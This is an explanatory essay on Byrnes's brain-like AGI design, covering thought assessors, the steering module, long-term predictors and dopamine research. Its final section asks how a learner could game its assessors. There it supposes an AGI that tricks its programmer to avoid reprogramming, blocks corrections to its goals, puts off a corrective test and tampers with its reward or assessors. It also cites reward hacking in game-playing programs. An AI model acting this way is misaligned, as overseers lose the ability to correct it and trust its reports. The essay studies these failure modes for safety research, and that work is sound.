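# Learned thought assessors and innate reward circuitry in brain-like AGI designs: can the learner game them?

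## What are thought assessors, and why would a brain-like AGI need them?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do the full range of things people do with their minds) that would use learning principles like those of the human brain. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the fullest account of how such a system might get its goals, in a series of posts published in 2022 and revised through 2026. In his design, one part of the system builds a model of the world and produces thoughts and plans. Another part, small and hard-coded, scores each thought as good or bad. Learned predictors, which Byrnes calls thought assessors, connect the two. Each takes the current thought as input and estimates one thing, such as whether pain is coming or whether the system is about to eat.

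The design is a hypothesis about the brain and a sketch for a machine that nobody has built.

### Reward, value and planning

The design belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical signal, the reward. Take a man who tries a slice of an unfamiliar cake and finds it delicious. The reward arrives with the first bite. The next day he turns into the street where the bakery stands. He has tasted nothing yet, but his situation has become more promising, and value is the measure of that promise. In the definition that *Putting desire on a budget*, a paper on dopamine, gives for one standard class of models, the value of a stimulus or action takes in all the future rewards that the animal can expect from it. The usual textbook formula is

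V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where the r's are the rewards at successive moments, E stands for the average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

The critic estimates value, and the actor chooses what to do. If the man finds the bakery shut, his prospects drop and no reward makes up for it, so δ = r + γV(next) − V(now) is negative. The critic then lowers its estimate for that street at that hour, and the actor becomes less likely to choose it.

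None of this requires him to understand anything about bakeries. Psychologists call behaviour "model-free" when it rests only on past reinforcement. *Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain* describes model-based behaviour as involving a mental model of the environment and deliberation over the outcomes of possible actions. The man knows that bakeries have telephones and opening hours, so he can work out that ordering ahead would get him the cake, though he has never done it. Byrnes uses "model-based reinforcement learning" loosely, for any system that learns from reward and plans using a learned model of the world.

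### A part that learns and a part that does not

Byrnes sorts brain regions by whether they "learn from scratch". *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022) defines such a region as one whose outputs at first help the animal no more than random outputs would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network that starts with random weights also learns from scratch in this sense. A brain region of this kind starts with no useful content, but it still has plenty of innate structure, including its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates.

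Byrnes puts more than 90% of the human brain by volume in this category. The cortex (counting the hippocampus and part of the amygdala) and the striatum make up about 80%, and the cerebellum about 10%. The rest, which is hard-coded, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. These regions can change too. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive after it has won many fights, but Byrnes regards this as closer to a counter in a computer program than to a learned model.

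The hard-coded part, the steering module, holds species-specific rules. Byrnes's post *Two subsystems* (2022) gives two examples: when cold, get goosebumps; when under-nourished, produce hunger and start rewarding the cortex for getting food. It compares such rules to the sections of a company's software that implement particular requirements. The steering module also has its own sensors. Visual signals, for example, go both to the visual cortex, which learns, and to the superior colliculus in the brainstem, which is mostly innate.

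| Part | Byrnes's name for it | Brain regions he assigns to it | What shapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Thought Generator | Roughly the cortex | Prediction of sensory input, and the steering module's verdicts |
| Thought assessors | Thought Assessors | Mainly the extended striatum, including parts of the amygdala | Corrections from the steering module |
| Steering module | Steering Subsystem | Hypothalamus and brainstem | Evolution, or a programmer |

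The earliest vertebrates already had a simple precursor of the cortex, and Byrnes thinks simpler versions of both parts of the brain have existed side by side for at least half a billion years. His picture resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 70s, but he rejects its claim that evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one.

Neuroscientists disagree about this division. In a summary he calls caricatured, Byrnes lists the modeller Randall O'Reilly among those who accept that the cortex learns from scratch. He lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among the opponents, because they hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind. He thinks Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model cognition with probabilistic programs would also disagree. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*,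 Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) treated the question as open. They thought a common learning mechanism across the cortex was plausible, but noted that the cortex contains more than forty cell types and that the degree of specialisation between its areas was still under debate.

Evidence from newborns should help test the hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch, since such a cortex could not produce useful behaviour at birth. Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson, who concluded in 1991 that structures below the cortex mainly control what newborns perceive and do. He also admits that such evidence is hard to interpret. A three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn, and researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns really imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how many facts about the brain he has explained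 by assuming the hypothesis. That is a reason to take it seriously, but it is weaker evidence than a direct test, particularly when the same person proposes the hypothesis and judges the explanations.

The dispute matters less for building a machine, where a programmer can decide which part learns and which part stays fixed, than for drawing conclusions about such a machine from the human brain. If the cortex held innate concepts in predictable places, the genome could connect reward circuits to them directly, and the brain would have less need for thought assessors.

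### The interface problem

A hard-coded rule works well when a hard-coded sensor can detect its trigger. To a mouse, a dark shape expanding in the upper part of its view often means a diving bird, and the mouse brainstem contains a detector for such shapes that connects directly to a circuit for running away. The genome could not have wired this circuit to the visual cortex instead. As *Two subsystems* explains, the visual cortex may or may not learn a pattern for expanding dark shapes, and even if it does, the genome doesn't specify which neurons will store it.

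The same difficulty applies to most human motives. People care about debt, popularity and cake from a particular shop, but the hypothalamus represents none of these. In a later essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Marblestone gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. Some innate circuit presumably produces the unpleasant signal, but no innate circuit can contain the concept "scientist". Marblestone relates this to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. Here the question is how a learned abstraction can trigger an innate reaction.

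Byrnes proposes letting a learning algorithm find the connection. An assessor starts with inputs from a great many of the learner's neurons and one signal to predict, such as salivation. Training then reduces the influence of inputs that don't help the prediction.

When the man first bites into the cake, taste signals travel both to his cortex and to a nucleus in the brainstem. The brainstem circuits follow fixed rules and respond with saliva, hormones and a strongly positive evaluation. His assessors had predicted a milder response, so the steering module sends them a correction. The neurons that represent "I am eating this cake" were active at that moment, so the assessors now give them more weight. From then on, just thinking about eating the cake raises the assessors' estimates. The steering module still has no representation of cake, but it now receives better forecasts of its own signals.

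The method works because the hard-coded circuitry only has to detect sugar once it is in the mouth. The assessor has to predict the sugar beforehand from any kind of thought, which is harder, but it has a lifetime of corrections to learn from.

Byrnes supposes that the brain has hundreds or perhaps thousands of assessors, for signals such as goosebumps, release of the stress hormone cortisol, crying and flight from a predator. One of them estimates valence, the steering module's overall rating of how good the current thought is. He calls the full set of estimates for one thought the scorecard. The scorecard has the same entries in the same places for every thought, however strange, so fixed circuitry can use it.

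### From thought to verdict

In this scheme, a thought is whatever the learner's world-model represents at a given moment, including perceptions, memories and plans. Suppose the man now feels sick and thinks of phoning the bakery to order a cake for next week.

The learner has produced this thought from the many that his senses and knowledge allow. (He could not make himself see a cake on an empty table.) The assessors take the active neurons as input and fill in the scorecard. The valence estimate is positive because cake has turned out well before. The estimate for "about to eat" rises a little, although the cake is a week away.

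The steering module then combines the scorecard with its own sensors, which register nausea. One of its fixed rules counts against eating while nauseous, so it rates the thought lower. For each entry on the scorecard, the module can use the assessor's estimate or replace it with its own signal, and Byrnes expects that real brains often do something in between. Its outputs include bodily reactions, corrections for the assessors, and the valence, which matters most for behaviour.

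If the valence is positive, the thought persists, grows stronger and can begin to drive action, and the man picks up the phone. If it is negative, the learner drops the thought and produces another. The man might picture the guests who will eat the cake, or think of himself as someone who plans ahead. The new thought gets its own scorecard, and its valence may be higher. On this view, much of decision-making consists of comparing thoughts one after another.

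The assessors keep adjusting towards the signals that the steering module sends back, while the learner keeps adjusting towards thoughts that receive high valence. In reinforcement learning terms, the learner combines the actor with the world model, and the assessors form a critic with many outputs instead of the usual one. Byrnes thinks long-range planning relies mostly on the valence estimate. The other entries matter mainly in the last seconds before an event, though he allows that they have some influence on people's distant plans, as with the nauseous man and his order.

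### Where the idea came from

The notion that hard-wired rewards train learned predictions is much older than Byrnes's series. O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, in *PVLV* (2007), built a model of Pavlovian conditioning, the process by which a dog comes to treat a bell as a sign of food. They wanted to explain why certain dopamine neurons fire at first when the food arrives and later, after training, when the bell sounds. Their model has a primary-value system, which carries the hard-wired worth of the food and learns to expect it, and a learned-value system, which picks up what the bell predicts. The learned-value system changes its connection weights by the rule

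Δw = ε(PV − LV)x

where x is the input from the bell, LV the learned value, PV the hard-wired reward and ε the learning rate. The rule operates only at moments when the animal is receiving a primary reward or expecting one. Otherwise the weights stay as they are, so the silence between bell and food does not erase the association. The target is always the hard-wired reward, which gives actual outcomes, in the paper's words, "the final say". Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020), in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, kept the two systems in a later version. The biology remains unsettled. *Timing and expectation of reward*, which presents a rival model, objects that the original gives no detailed account of how the brain times an expected reward.

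O'Reilly's model concerns a single quantity, reward. Marblestone and colleagues argued in 2016 that the brain trains its regions on many different cost functions, which are numbers that a learning process works to reduce. One of their examples, from Ullman and co-workers, is how an infant could learn what hands look like without anyone labelling them. A crude innate detector responds when one object sets another moving, and the first object is usually a hand. Those moments serve as training examples for a second system, which learns to recognise hands by their appearance, including hands that the detector would miss. Marblestone and colleagues also proposed that evolution had separated the brain's cost functions from its learning algorithm, so that it could change what an animal learns without redesigning how it learns.

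Byrnes's series turns this into a specific circuit in which hard-coded signals train the assessors, and the assessors' estimates go back into the hard-coded circuitry that computes the verdict. This matters in practice because programmers could put anything they liked in the "reward function slot" of a brain-like AGI's source code (*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes's announcement of the 2026 revision), but nobody yet knows what would make the system care whether people live or die.

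In the *Asterisk* essay, Marblestone endorses the framework but calls it "far from validated in its details". Some of his evidence bears on the assessors. Dopamine neurons in young songbirds fire according to how closely a note matches the memorised song of a tutor, which indicates that a reward signal can depend on learned content. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each projecting to its own compartment of a learning centre, which is roughly the wiring that a set of separately trained predictors would need. Neither finding shows that mammals have thought assessors of the kind Byrnes describes. Marblestone adds that if large language models can reach general intelligence without an architecture of this sort, the theory has little relevance to their safety.

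In systems with this architecture, the learner produces the thoughts that the assessors receive as input, and the assessors help set the reward that trains the learner. Training therefore favours thoughts that score well. A vivid daydream about cake may activate many of the same neurons as a workable plan to get cake, and so score well too. A learner games an assessor when it raises the assessor's estimate without a matching rise in what the assessor is meant to predict. This could happen through ordinary training, without any intention to deceive. Could a learner do this well enough to get reward it hasn't earned, and what in the design would prevent it?

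## How does a learned prediction become a reward?

In Byrnes's design, the number that determines whether a thought is kept often comes directly from an assessor. The circuit that makes this possible extends a simpler one, which predicts a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. Feeding the simpler circuit's output back into its own training signal lets it predict minutes or hours ahead.

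### Predicting a signal a moment early

Suppose stray balls keep hitting a golfer in the face, each time half a second after somebody shouts "Fore!". Before long he flinches at the shout. Byrnes calls a circuit that can learn this a short-term predictor. Its input, the context, is a large bundle of signals, many of them useless for the task. Its output here is a command to flinch. It also receives a supervisor signal, which shows a moment later what the output should have been. In symbols,

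p = f(x, θ)

where x is the context, p the output, and θ the adjustable settings, such as the strengths of synapses. If the supervisor signal s arrives 0.3 seconds later (a figure Byrnes uses only as an example), the error is

e = s(0.3 seconds later) − p

and learning shifts θ slightly in whichever direction would have made the error smaller.

This is supervised learning. Each error has a size and a sign, which determine how to correct the prediction. A system that learns only from reward gets a score for what it did and has to try other things to find out what would have scored better. Byrnes expects evolution to have used supervised learning wherever a suitable supervisor signal exists. A blow to the face provides such a signal, but nothing in a mathematician's brain can supply the step she should have tried in a failed proof, so she has to use trial and error.

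For a thought assessor, the context is the current thought, and the supervisor signal comes from the steering module.

### Closing the loop

A lead of 0.3 seconds is enough for a flinch, but digestion goes faster if the body starts making enzymes well before the meal. Byrnes works through this case in his post *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, where an assessor estimates how much enzyme the body should be making. The steering module usually uses that estimate. If food is already in the mouth and enzymes are short, the module increases production regardless of the estimate. If production has gone on for a long time and no food has come, the module stops it.

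The module also sends the figure it settled on back to the assessor as the supervisor signal:

s = (1 − g)p + gh

Here h is ground truth from the module's own sensors and rules, and g is the weight given to h. The module defers when g = 0, so s equals p, and overrides when g = 1, so s equals h. Byrnes draws this as a two-way switch, with g always 0 or 1. Values in between represent the blends he expects in real brains.

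Training pulls each output towards the s that arrives 0.3 seconds later. Writing p′, g′ and h′ for the values at that later moment, the error becomes

e = (p′ − p) + g′(h′ − p′)

The term p′ − p is the change in the assessor's own output. The rest is the correction from ground truth, which disappears when the module defers.

If the module defers and the thought stays the same, the same input goes into the same function, so p′ = p, the error is zero, and the assessor learns nothing. An estimate of 0.9 for "food is coming" produces no error whether or not food is coming, because the circuit is comparing the estimate with a copy of itself.

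During an override, if the thought doesn't change, the error is g′(h′ − p). This moves p towards h′, more slowly when the override is partial than when it is full. Ground truth may also differ from one occasion to the next. Someone who sits down at a certain café might get food half the time (h = 1) and give up waiting the other half (h = 0). The upward and downward corrections cancel when p is 0.5. In general, p settles at the average of the ground truths, weighted by each override's g. Time spent deferring doesn't affect that average.

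The assessor therefore learns to output the next ground truth to arrive, or its average if the outcome varies. Byrnes calls the whole loop a long-term predictor. A correction 0.3 seconds before the food arrives also affects the estimate from four minutes earlier if the thought was the same at both times, because the two estimates are then the same calculation and depend on the same θ.

When the thought changes, the assessor can learn without any ground truth, much as the critic did when the man found the bakery shut. The module is still deferring, so the later estimate becomes the target for the earlier thought. Learning in this direction makes sense because the later thought usually rests on better information. But if the later estimate is mistaken, the error will spread back to the thoughts that led up to it.

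Some changes of thought should not cause any learning. A student might be wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation when her phone alarm reminds her of an appointment. How pleasant the appointment is has no bearing on whether she should take the square root. In 2026 Byrnes added a mechanism that briefly drops the learning rate to zero in such cases. He tentatively identifies it with a pause in the firing of certain neurons in the striatum, which a sudden shift of attention can trigger. He thinks that without something like it, people could not leave a plan half finished, do something else and come back to it with their motivation intact.

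The argument also has a technical gap. While the module defers, an output that repeats exactly every 0.3 seconds would match its own later copy and so produce zero error, just as a steady output would. Byrnes grants this but replies that a fixed function of unchanging inputs cannot start oscillating. That seems right as long as the context contains nothing that works like a clock. He expects the circuit to be stable, but he has only traced its behaviour in his head and has not simulated it.

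### Thirty seconds on the stairs

One assessor estimates valence, and this is where the loop starts to matter for motivation. In Byrnes's example, a cold person downstairs thinks of putting on a cosy sweater that is upstairs, thirty seconds away. The steering module can detect warmth and the feel of soft wool on the skin, but it detects neither during those thirty seconds, so something else has to keep the person going up the stairs.

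Suppose, using made-up numbers, that valence runs from −1 to 1. Because the sweater is new, the thought of putting it on starts with an estimated valence of only 0.1, just enough to get her off the sofa on a quiet evening. On the stairs, the module defers to the estimate (g = 0), so the valence of her thought stays at 0.1. Once the sweater is on, the module overrides the estimate with a ground truth of 0.9. Suppose each wearing closes half of the gap between the estimate and the ground truth.

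| Trip | Valence on the stairs | Ground truth once the sweater is on | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

On the third trip she might think of the sofa again halfway up. If that thought scores 0.6, the thought of the sweater still scores higher, at 0.7, and she keeps climbing. That 0.7 is the assessor's own output, which the steering module has passed on unchanged as the thought's valence. Valence also trains the learner to produce more thoughts of the same kind, so the assessor's prediction now acts as a reward.

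The table assumes that a correction made upstairs reaches the bottom of the stairs in a single trip. Standard temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the one that follows it, can be much slower. If every moment of the climb had its own separate representation, value would move back one moment per trip. Thirty seconds contain a hundred moments of 0.3 seconds, so the bottom of the stairs would first gain value after about a hundred trips. Byrnes calculates that, by the same reasoning, planning a holiday a month ahead would take practice on about ten million earlier holidays.

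He answers that the idea "I'm going to put on my sweater" stays active from the sofa to the drawer, even as the view changes. The assessor receives the idea as part of the context throughout, so one correction can link the idea directly to the pleasure.

The idea's share of the correction depends on what else is active at the time. Suppose the sight of the open drawer, the feel of the wool and the bedroom light share the credit equally with the idea. The first trip raises the total estimate by 0.4, but only 0.1 of that belongs to the idea, so the next climb begins at 0.2 instead of 0.5. Later trips would make up the difference, partly through the step-by-step method. Learning would still take far fewer than a hundred trips, but the single leap in Byrnes's account is the best case.

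### The next reward or the sum of them all

*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) sets out the textbook temporal-difference rule, which trains each estimate towards r + γV(next), or towards r alone if the next state ends the episode. The δ in the bakery example uses this target. Because the rule adds the reward to the later estimate, value is the discounted total of future rewards. Byrnes's switch instead replaces the later estimate with ground truth, so value approximates the next ground truth, whenever that comes.

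If the pain of a stubbed toe counts as −0.5 per second, summation without discounting gives −10 for 20 seconds of pain and −20 for 40 seconds. The switch gives −0.5 for both. Byrnes prefers the switch as a description of the brain because people don't remember the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later may not remember which was which. Psychologists call a related pattern the peak-end rule, in which people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and by how it ended.

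The toe example is weak evidence, as Byrnes partly concedes, because either circuit can reproduce the other's behavior if the reward is allowed to depend on the current estimate. In the error equation above, a summation circuit with no discounting and a reward of g′(h′ − p′) produces exactly the same error as the switch. Observing what an animal learns would therefore not show which circuit its brain contains unless we also knew what serves as reward in its brain.

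In some tasks, summation and the switch assign the same value to every position. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, received one reward per game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. For this task, the two methods differ only in how they describe the moves before the end. With summation, each of those moves earns a reward of zero. With the switch, it earns no reward signal, because an override with h = 0 would set the position's value to zero even if the position was a winning one.

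Writing the switch's output as gh + (1 − g)p gives the textbook formula again, with gh as the reward and 1 − g as the discount. Reinforcement learning researchers already use discounts that vary from moment to moment. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) describes general value functions, which predict the total of any chosen signal up to a terminating event, where the discount becomes zero. A full override is such an event. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) also allows a "soft termination", where the discount falls to a small positive number and some of what happens afterwards still counts. An override with g = 0.95 is a soft termination with a discount of 0.05.

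These methods can also predict signals other than reward. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2011) used temporal-difference learning to predict many signals of different kinds at once, at several time scales, which is close to a bank of thought assessors. The paper notes that even the best possible weights leave some error if the inputs lack the needed information. The same limit would apply to thought assessors, whose inputs are whatever the learner represents. Thought assessors differ in the effects of their predictions. Forecasting a sensor reading doesn't change it, but an assessor's forecast of digestion can trigger the release of enzymes, and its forecast of valence can keep a thought active.

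The switch looks short-sighted. If eating a jelly bean now means a monster will bite off your arm tomorrow, the next ground truth after eating is a sweet taste, and the loss of the arm comes later. Byrnes thinks the switch copes well enough, because a person who considers the jelly bean is also thinking about tomorrow, and that thought scores badly. This answer relies more on the learner. A summation circuit with enough experience of such monsters would lower the value of eating even if the person didn't think about tomorrow, whereas with the switch, the bad outcome counts mainly if the learner includes it in the thought that the assessors receive.

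### What can overrule the valence guess

While the module defers to the assessor, the valence it issues equals the assessor's output, which Byrnes calls the valence guess. He accepts that all the information that determines which thoughts survive then comes from the learned part of the brain, even though the signal passes through the hard-coded part.

One reason for the module to override the assessor's guess is input from its own sensors. If they register both thirst and water on the tongue, the module can issue a high valence even when the guess is low.

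This kind of ground truth depends on the state of the body as well as on the event. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings from dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region involved in reward, while rats tasted a salty solution. Normally the neurons' activity fell below baseline and the rats held back from licking. After the rats were depleted of sodium, they licked vigorously at the same taste, and the neurons' activity peaked higher than it had for sugar. A fixed rule that combines taste with sodium level would give this result, though the recordings do not show where in the brain the two are combined.

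The other basis is the rest of the scorecard. Byrnes's main evidence for this is the Dead Sea salt experiment. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that when a certain metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of brine three times as salty as seawater. The rats learned to avoid the lever. They were then injected with drugs that created a strong salt appetite, a state they had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt in the new state.

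Byrnes explains the result in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). The lever makes one assessor predict the taste of salt, say at 0.9, whether or not the rat needs salt. The valence guess has been trained only on disgust, so it might be −0.7. The steering module has a fixed rule that treats salt as good when sodium is low, so it discards the −0.7 and issues a positive valence. If the rat had only a valence assessor, it would have had to taste the brine again before changing its behaviour.

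Robinson and Berridge conclude that their result contradicts temporal-difference models, in which a cue's appeal comes from past outcomes. It does contradict a model that has only a single learned value. The result is compatible with Byrnes's circuit, which combines a learned prediction of salt with an innate rule, but it is also compatible with explanations that don't require a separate predictor for salt. Robinson and Berridge propose one, in which the brain recomputes desire from the learned cue and the current state of the body.

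In the salt case, the number that replaces the valence guess is not strictly ground truth, because it depends on another assessor's estimate. In a more everyday example from Byrnes, someone lying alone in bed thinks of something funny and laughs, and the laughter feels good. In his model, the steering module has overridden the valence guess with a positive value, even though a thought set off the sequence and nothing outside the person's head has changed.

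Such overrides do not always happen when they would be useful. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before. They behaved as if they had to learn from experience how valuable sugar water is when they are thirsty, whereas the salt-deprived rats apparently needed no such experience with salt.

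Byrnes suspects that timing explains the difference. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the brine came as soon as the lever withdrew. The thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that forecasts of bodily events such as tasting or drinking fade within seconds if there is a delay or distraction, while the valence guess reaches much further ahead. The explanation came after the results, but other findings support it. Rats that were trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever for food, but mostly did not go to the dispenser to get it. In a later experiment on the same question, published in 1995, prior experience mattered only slightly for almost immediate outcomes and more for distant ones.

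Dickinson has described a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth. On Byrnes's reading, the valence guess was enough to send him out, and the assessor that could have stopped him responded only when he had nearly arrived. For a plan whose reward is months away, the forecasts of bodily events would stay close to zero until near the end, which leaves the steering module with little reason to override the valence guess.

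## In what ways could the learner game its assessors?

### A test for gaming

A learner has gamed an assessor if the assessor's estimate rises while the event it forecasts, such as food reaching the mouth, becomes no more likely. The event has to lie outside the circuit, because when the steering module defers to the assessor, its signal only copies the estimate. Even the ground-truth signal can be wrong if the learner has tampered with a sensor. Valence sums up many things, so its estimate is compared with the value that the module's fixed rules would give if its sensors were intact and the plan's outcome were known.

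Many thoughts score well and pass this test. Someone who doesn't feel like exercising might think "I'm going to the gym so that I can get strong", and the appeal of getting strong may outweigh her reluctance to go. Thinking about the benefit raised the thought's score, but the score was accurate if she goes and gets stronger.

Other estimates are wrong without any gaming. Byrnes's post *The technical alignment problem* (2022) gives an example in which Tessa punches a man who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and he is uneasy around Jessa afterwards. His assessors have learned something false, but the error did not cause him to think of Jessa. When an assessor overrates a thought, gaming becomes possible, and it begins when training or search makes the learner produce that thought more often because it is overrated.

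An assessor's score can also be an accurate prediction of a reward that was given for the wrong thing. In the racing game Coast Runners, an AI-controlled boat collected points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. Another program learned to avoid losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. An assessor that predicted either result would have been correct. The distinction between a bad prediction and a bad reward is less clear when designers can punish only the lies they catch. An assessor that gives a good score to an undetectable lie has predicted the reward correctly, but its score does not reflect the purpose of the punishment.

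The learner could game an assessor in five ways, and they call for different abilities.

| What the learner does | What it must be able to do | Must it understand its own design? |
|---|---|---|
| Dwells on thoughts that trigger a signal | Imagine things that are not happening | No |
| Turns its attention away from thoughts that score badly | Replace one thought with another | No |
| Finds unusual thoughts or plans that the assessor misjudges | Combine familiar ideas into new ones | No |
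| Avoids experiences that would correct the assessor | Influence what it will observe next | No, but understanding lets it do so deliberately |
| Alters the assessor, the steering module or the reward signal | Reach the machinery, or shape what the assessor learns | Only for a planned change |

### Dwelling and looking away

Some people can cry on demand by thinking of something sad, such as kittens shivering in cold rain, which is Byrnes's example. The neurons that represent the kittens in his world-model help him recognise cold kittens and reason about them. The assessor for crying also takes input from these neurons, and it has learned that their activity tends to precede tears. When he pictures the kittens, the assessor's estimate that he will cry rises. No kitten is cold, but the steering module defers to the estimate and triggers the tears, so the prediction comes true only because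 the module acted on it.

This control is indirect. Byrnes once badly wanted not to cry while his boss was yelling at him, and he cried anyway.

An actor makes himself cry to serve a scene, but a learner needs no further purpose for raising its own valence estimate, because its training favours high scores. For example, a brain-like AGI whose designers reward it for solar cells that do well in a bench test could repeatedly picture the engineers reading out a record result. That thought would keep scoring well for as long as the innate reward circuitry deferred to the assessor's estimate.

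Imagining an appealing outcome can help with planning. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes describes working out how to open a coconut. He keeps the open coconut in mind and searches for a first step that could plausibly lead to it. The appeal of the open coconut raises the score of every half-formed idea along the way, which keeps him from giving up. But the same boost can also make imagining the outcome a substitute for searching for a way to reach it.

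People seem to learn some restraint about this. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that much reward is available at will, and gives the example of a solitaire player who could claim a win at any moment. She waits for the cards because she remembers that cheating has always made the win worthless. On his account, such rewards stay satisfying only if people tie them to distinct, infrequent occasions outside their control. If he is right, dwelling tends to become less rewarding the more people do it. A machine would have the same protection only if something in its design made easy wins unsatisfying.

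The boost also works in reverse. A designer brainstorming how his new widget might fail has to keep its failure in mind, which lowers the score of every thought in the search. He is likely to drop the exercise at the first excuse, leaving his estimate of the widget high and the widget no better. Byrnes thinks this is why the search for flaws often goes to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail. The solar-cell AGI might drop the question of how its cell degrades in sunlight for the same reason. Byrnes expects future AIs to engage in motivated reasoning too, though he thinks it may not matter much.

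The learner can't always escape a bad score by turning to another thought. A parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, and each thought scores badly. Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample to his claim that an appealing ending drives brainstorming. He explains it by involuntary attention. Anxiety, like a bad itch, restricts which thoughts the cortex can produce, so when the parent drops one frightening thought, the next is also about the danger. For the itch, he thinks the signal runs from the brainstem directly to the pathways that control attention, bypassing valence.

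### Plans that nobody has tried

An assessor can judge a new thought only by matching pieces of it to older thoughts for which it has received corrections. Suppose the man who loves cake is considering careers. He rejects accountancy and teaching because he has done both and his assessors have learned that they are tedious. Running a bakery scores well because cake and grateful guests have always turned out well for him, and he has no memory of starting work at three in the morning.

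He kept comparing plans until one scored well, and this favoured the bakery, whose drawbacks his assessors had never had to learn. If the bakery had just occurred to him, its high score would have been an honest error. The more plans he compares, the more his assessors tend to overestimate the one that scores highest.

A brain-like AGI would constantly have to assess ideas unlike any it had been rewarded for, because people would build it to have new ideas. *The technical alignment problem* mentions inventing something, killing the operator and opening a wormhole to another dimension as ideas that such a system could have without any past reward to guide its assessors' estimates. An AGI designing solar cells might propose a material that resembles its past successes in every respect the assessors have learned to weigh, but that disintegrates in rain.

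To game its assessors, the learner only needs a way to generate candidates and keep the ones that score well. It doesn't need to understand the assessors. In one real case, an evolutionary search for image-classification programs made variants and kept the best performers. It found a program that inferred each image's label from where the file was stored on the hard drive. The labels were correct, so the score was accurate and the program hadn't gamed an assessor, but the case shows that a blind search can find a gap its designers overlooked.

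### Keeping corrections away

A person who would hate to doubt a belief has learned from experience that reading a good argument against it and thinking it over honestly may lead him to doubt it. His assessors score that outcome badly and, because people plan ahead, they also give a low score to opening a book that contains such an argument, so he doesn't open it.

A learner cannot choose its beliefs directly. In Byrnes's model, beliefs change to fit what the senses report, so a man who looks into an empty wallet finds it empty even if he hoped for money. But valence influences what he looks at, and can bias his beliefs that way. *Valence & Beliefs* gives the example of somebody who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He searches for news stories about violent socialists, reads the top fifty, and avoids thinking too hard about what he is doing. Ordinary learning from these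 stories then produces a sincere belief. His assessors now receive thoughts built on a distorted picture of the world, even if they work correctly.

Avoidance can also arise without foresight. *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), an earlier essay by Byrnes, imagines a camper called Ned whose whole brain learns by a single rule: when something bad happens, change every synapse to make it less likely next time. Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards camping appeals to him less, which is the intended lesson, but he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling or to recognise the black shape as a spider. According to Byrnes, real brains avoid the recognition failure because low-level perception learns from prediction, not reward. But reward does train actions, including opening one's eyes.

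A bench test would correct the solar-cell AGI's estimate. If the AGI keeps refining the design and puts off the test, its estimate can stay high, however poor the cell is.

A more capable system might identify people as the source of correction. In *The technical alignment problem*, an AGI that wants to cure cancer notices its programmer opening her laptop. The thought of letting her reprogram it scores badly because that would make a cure less likely, while the thought of tricking her scores well. Ordinary corrections to the assessors also change what the system wants, so it could block those for the same reason. Unlike Ned, this system would have to know that something can change its goals.

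### Reaching the machinery

Cocaine can make a person feel wonderful when nothing good has happened. People discovered this by taking it, decades before anyone knew that it binds to the proteins that clear dopamine from around neurons.

A machine might overwrite the reward stored in its memory or edit an assessor's settings, and the consequences depend on which part it changes. In the formula s = (1 − g)p + gh, editing the valence assessor raises the estimate p. The steering module passes on the higher value while it defers to the assessor, but its next override begins to pull the estimate back down. Changes to the steering module are harder to undo because they alter either g, which determines when the module overrides, or h, the ground truth. If h were false, each override would reinforce the inflated estimate. Overwriting s bypasses both p and h, and since the assessors train on s, they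 would learn to predict the false value.

Even if its code were perfectly secure, a learner could influence what its assessors learn by having the right thought active when a correction arrives. For example, someone who hates running might deliberately think about the run while enjoying the hot shower afterwards. Byrnes believes that people can sometimes make themselves like what they hate, but that it takes planning and some skill at observing their own minds. An AGI could do the same if it knew enough about how it learns and had a reason to want the change.

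### Is "gaming" the right word?

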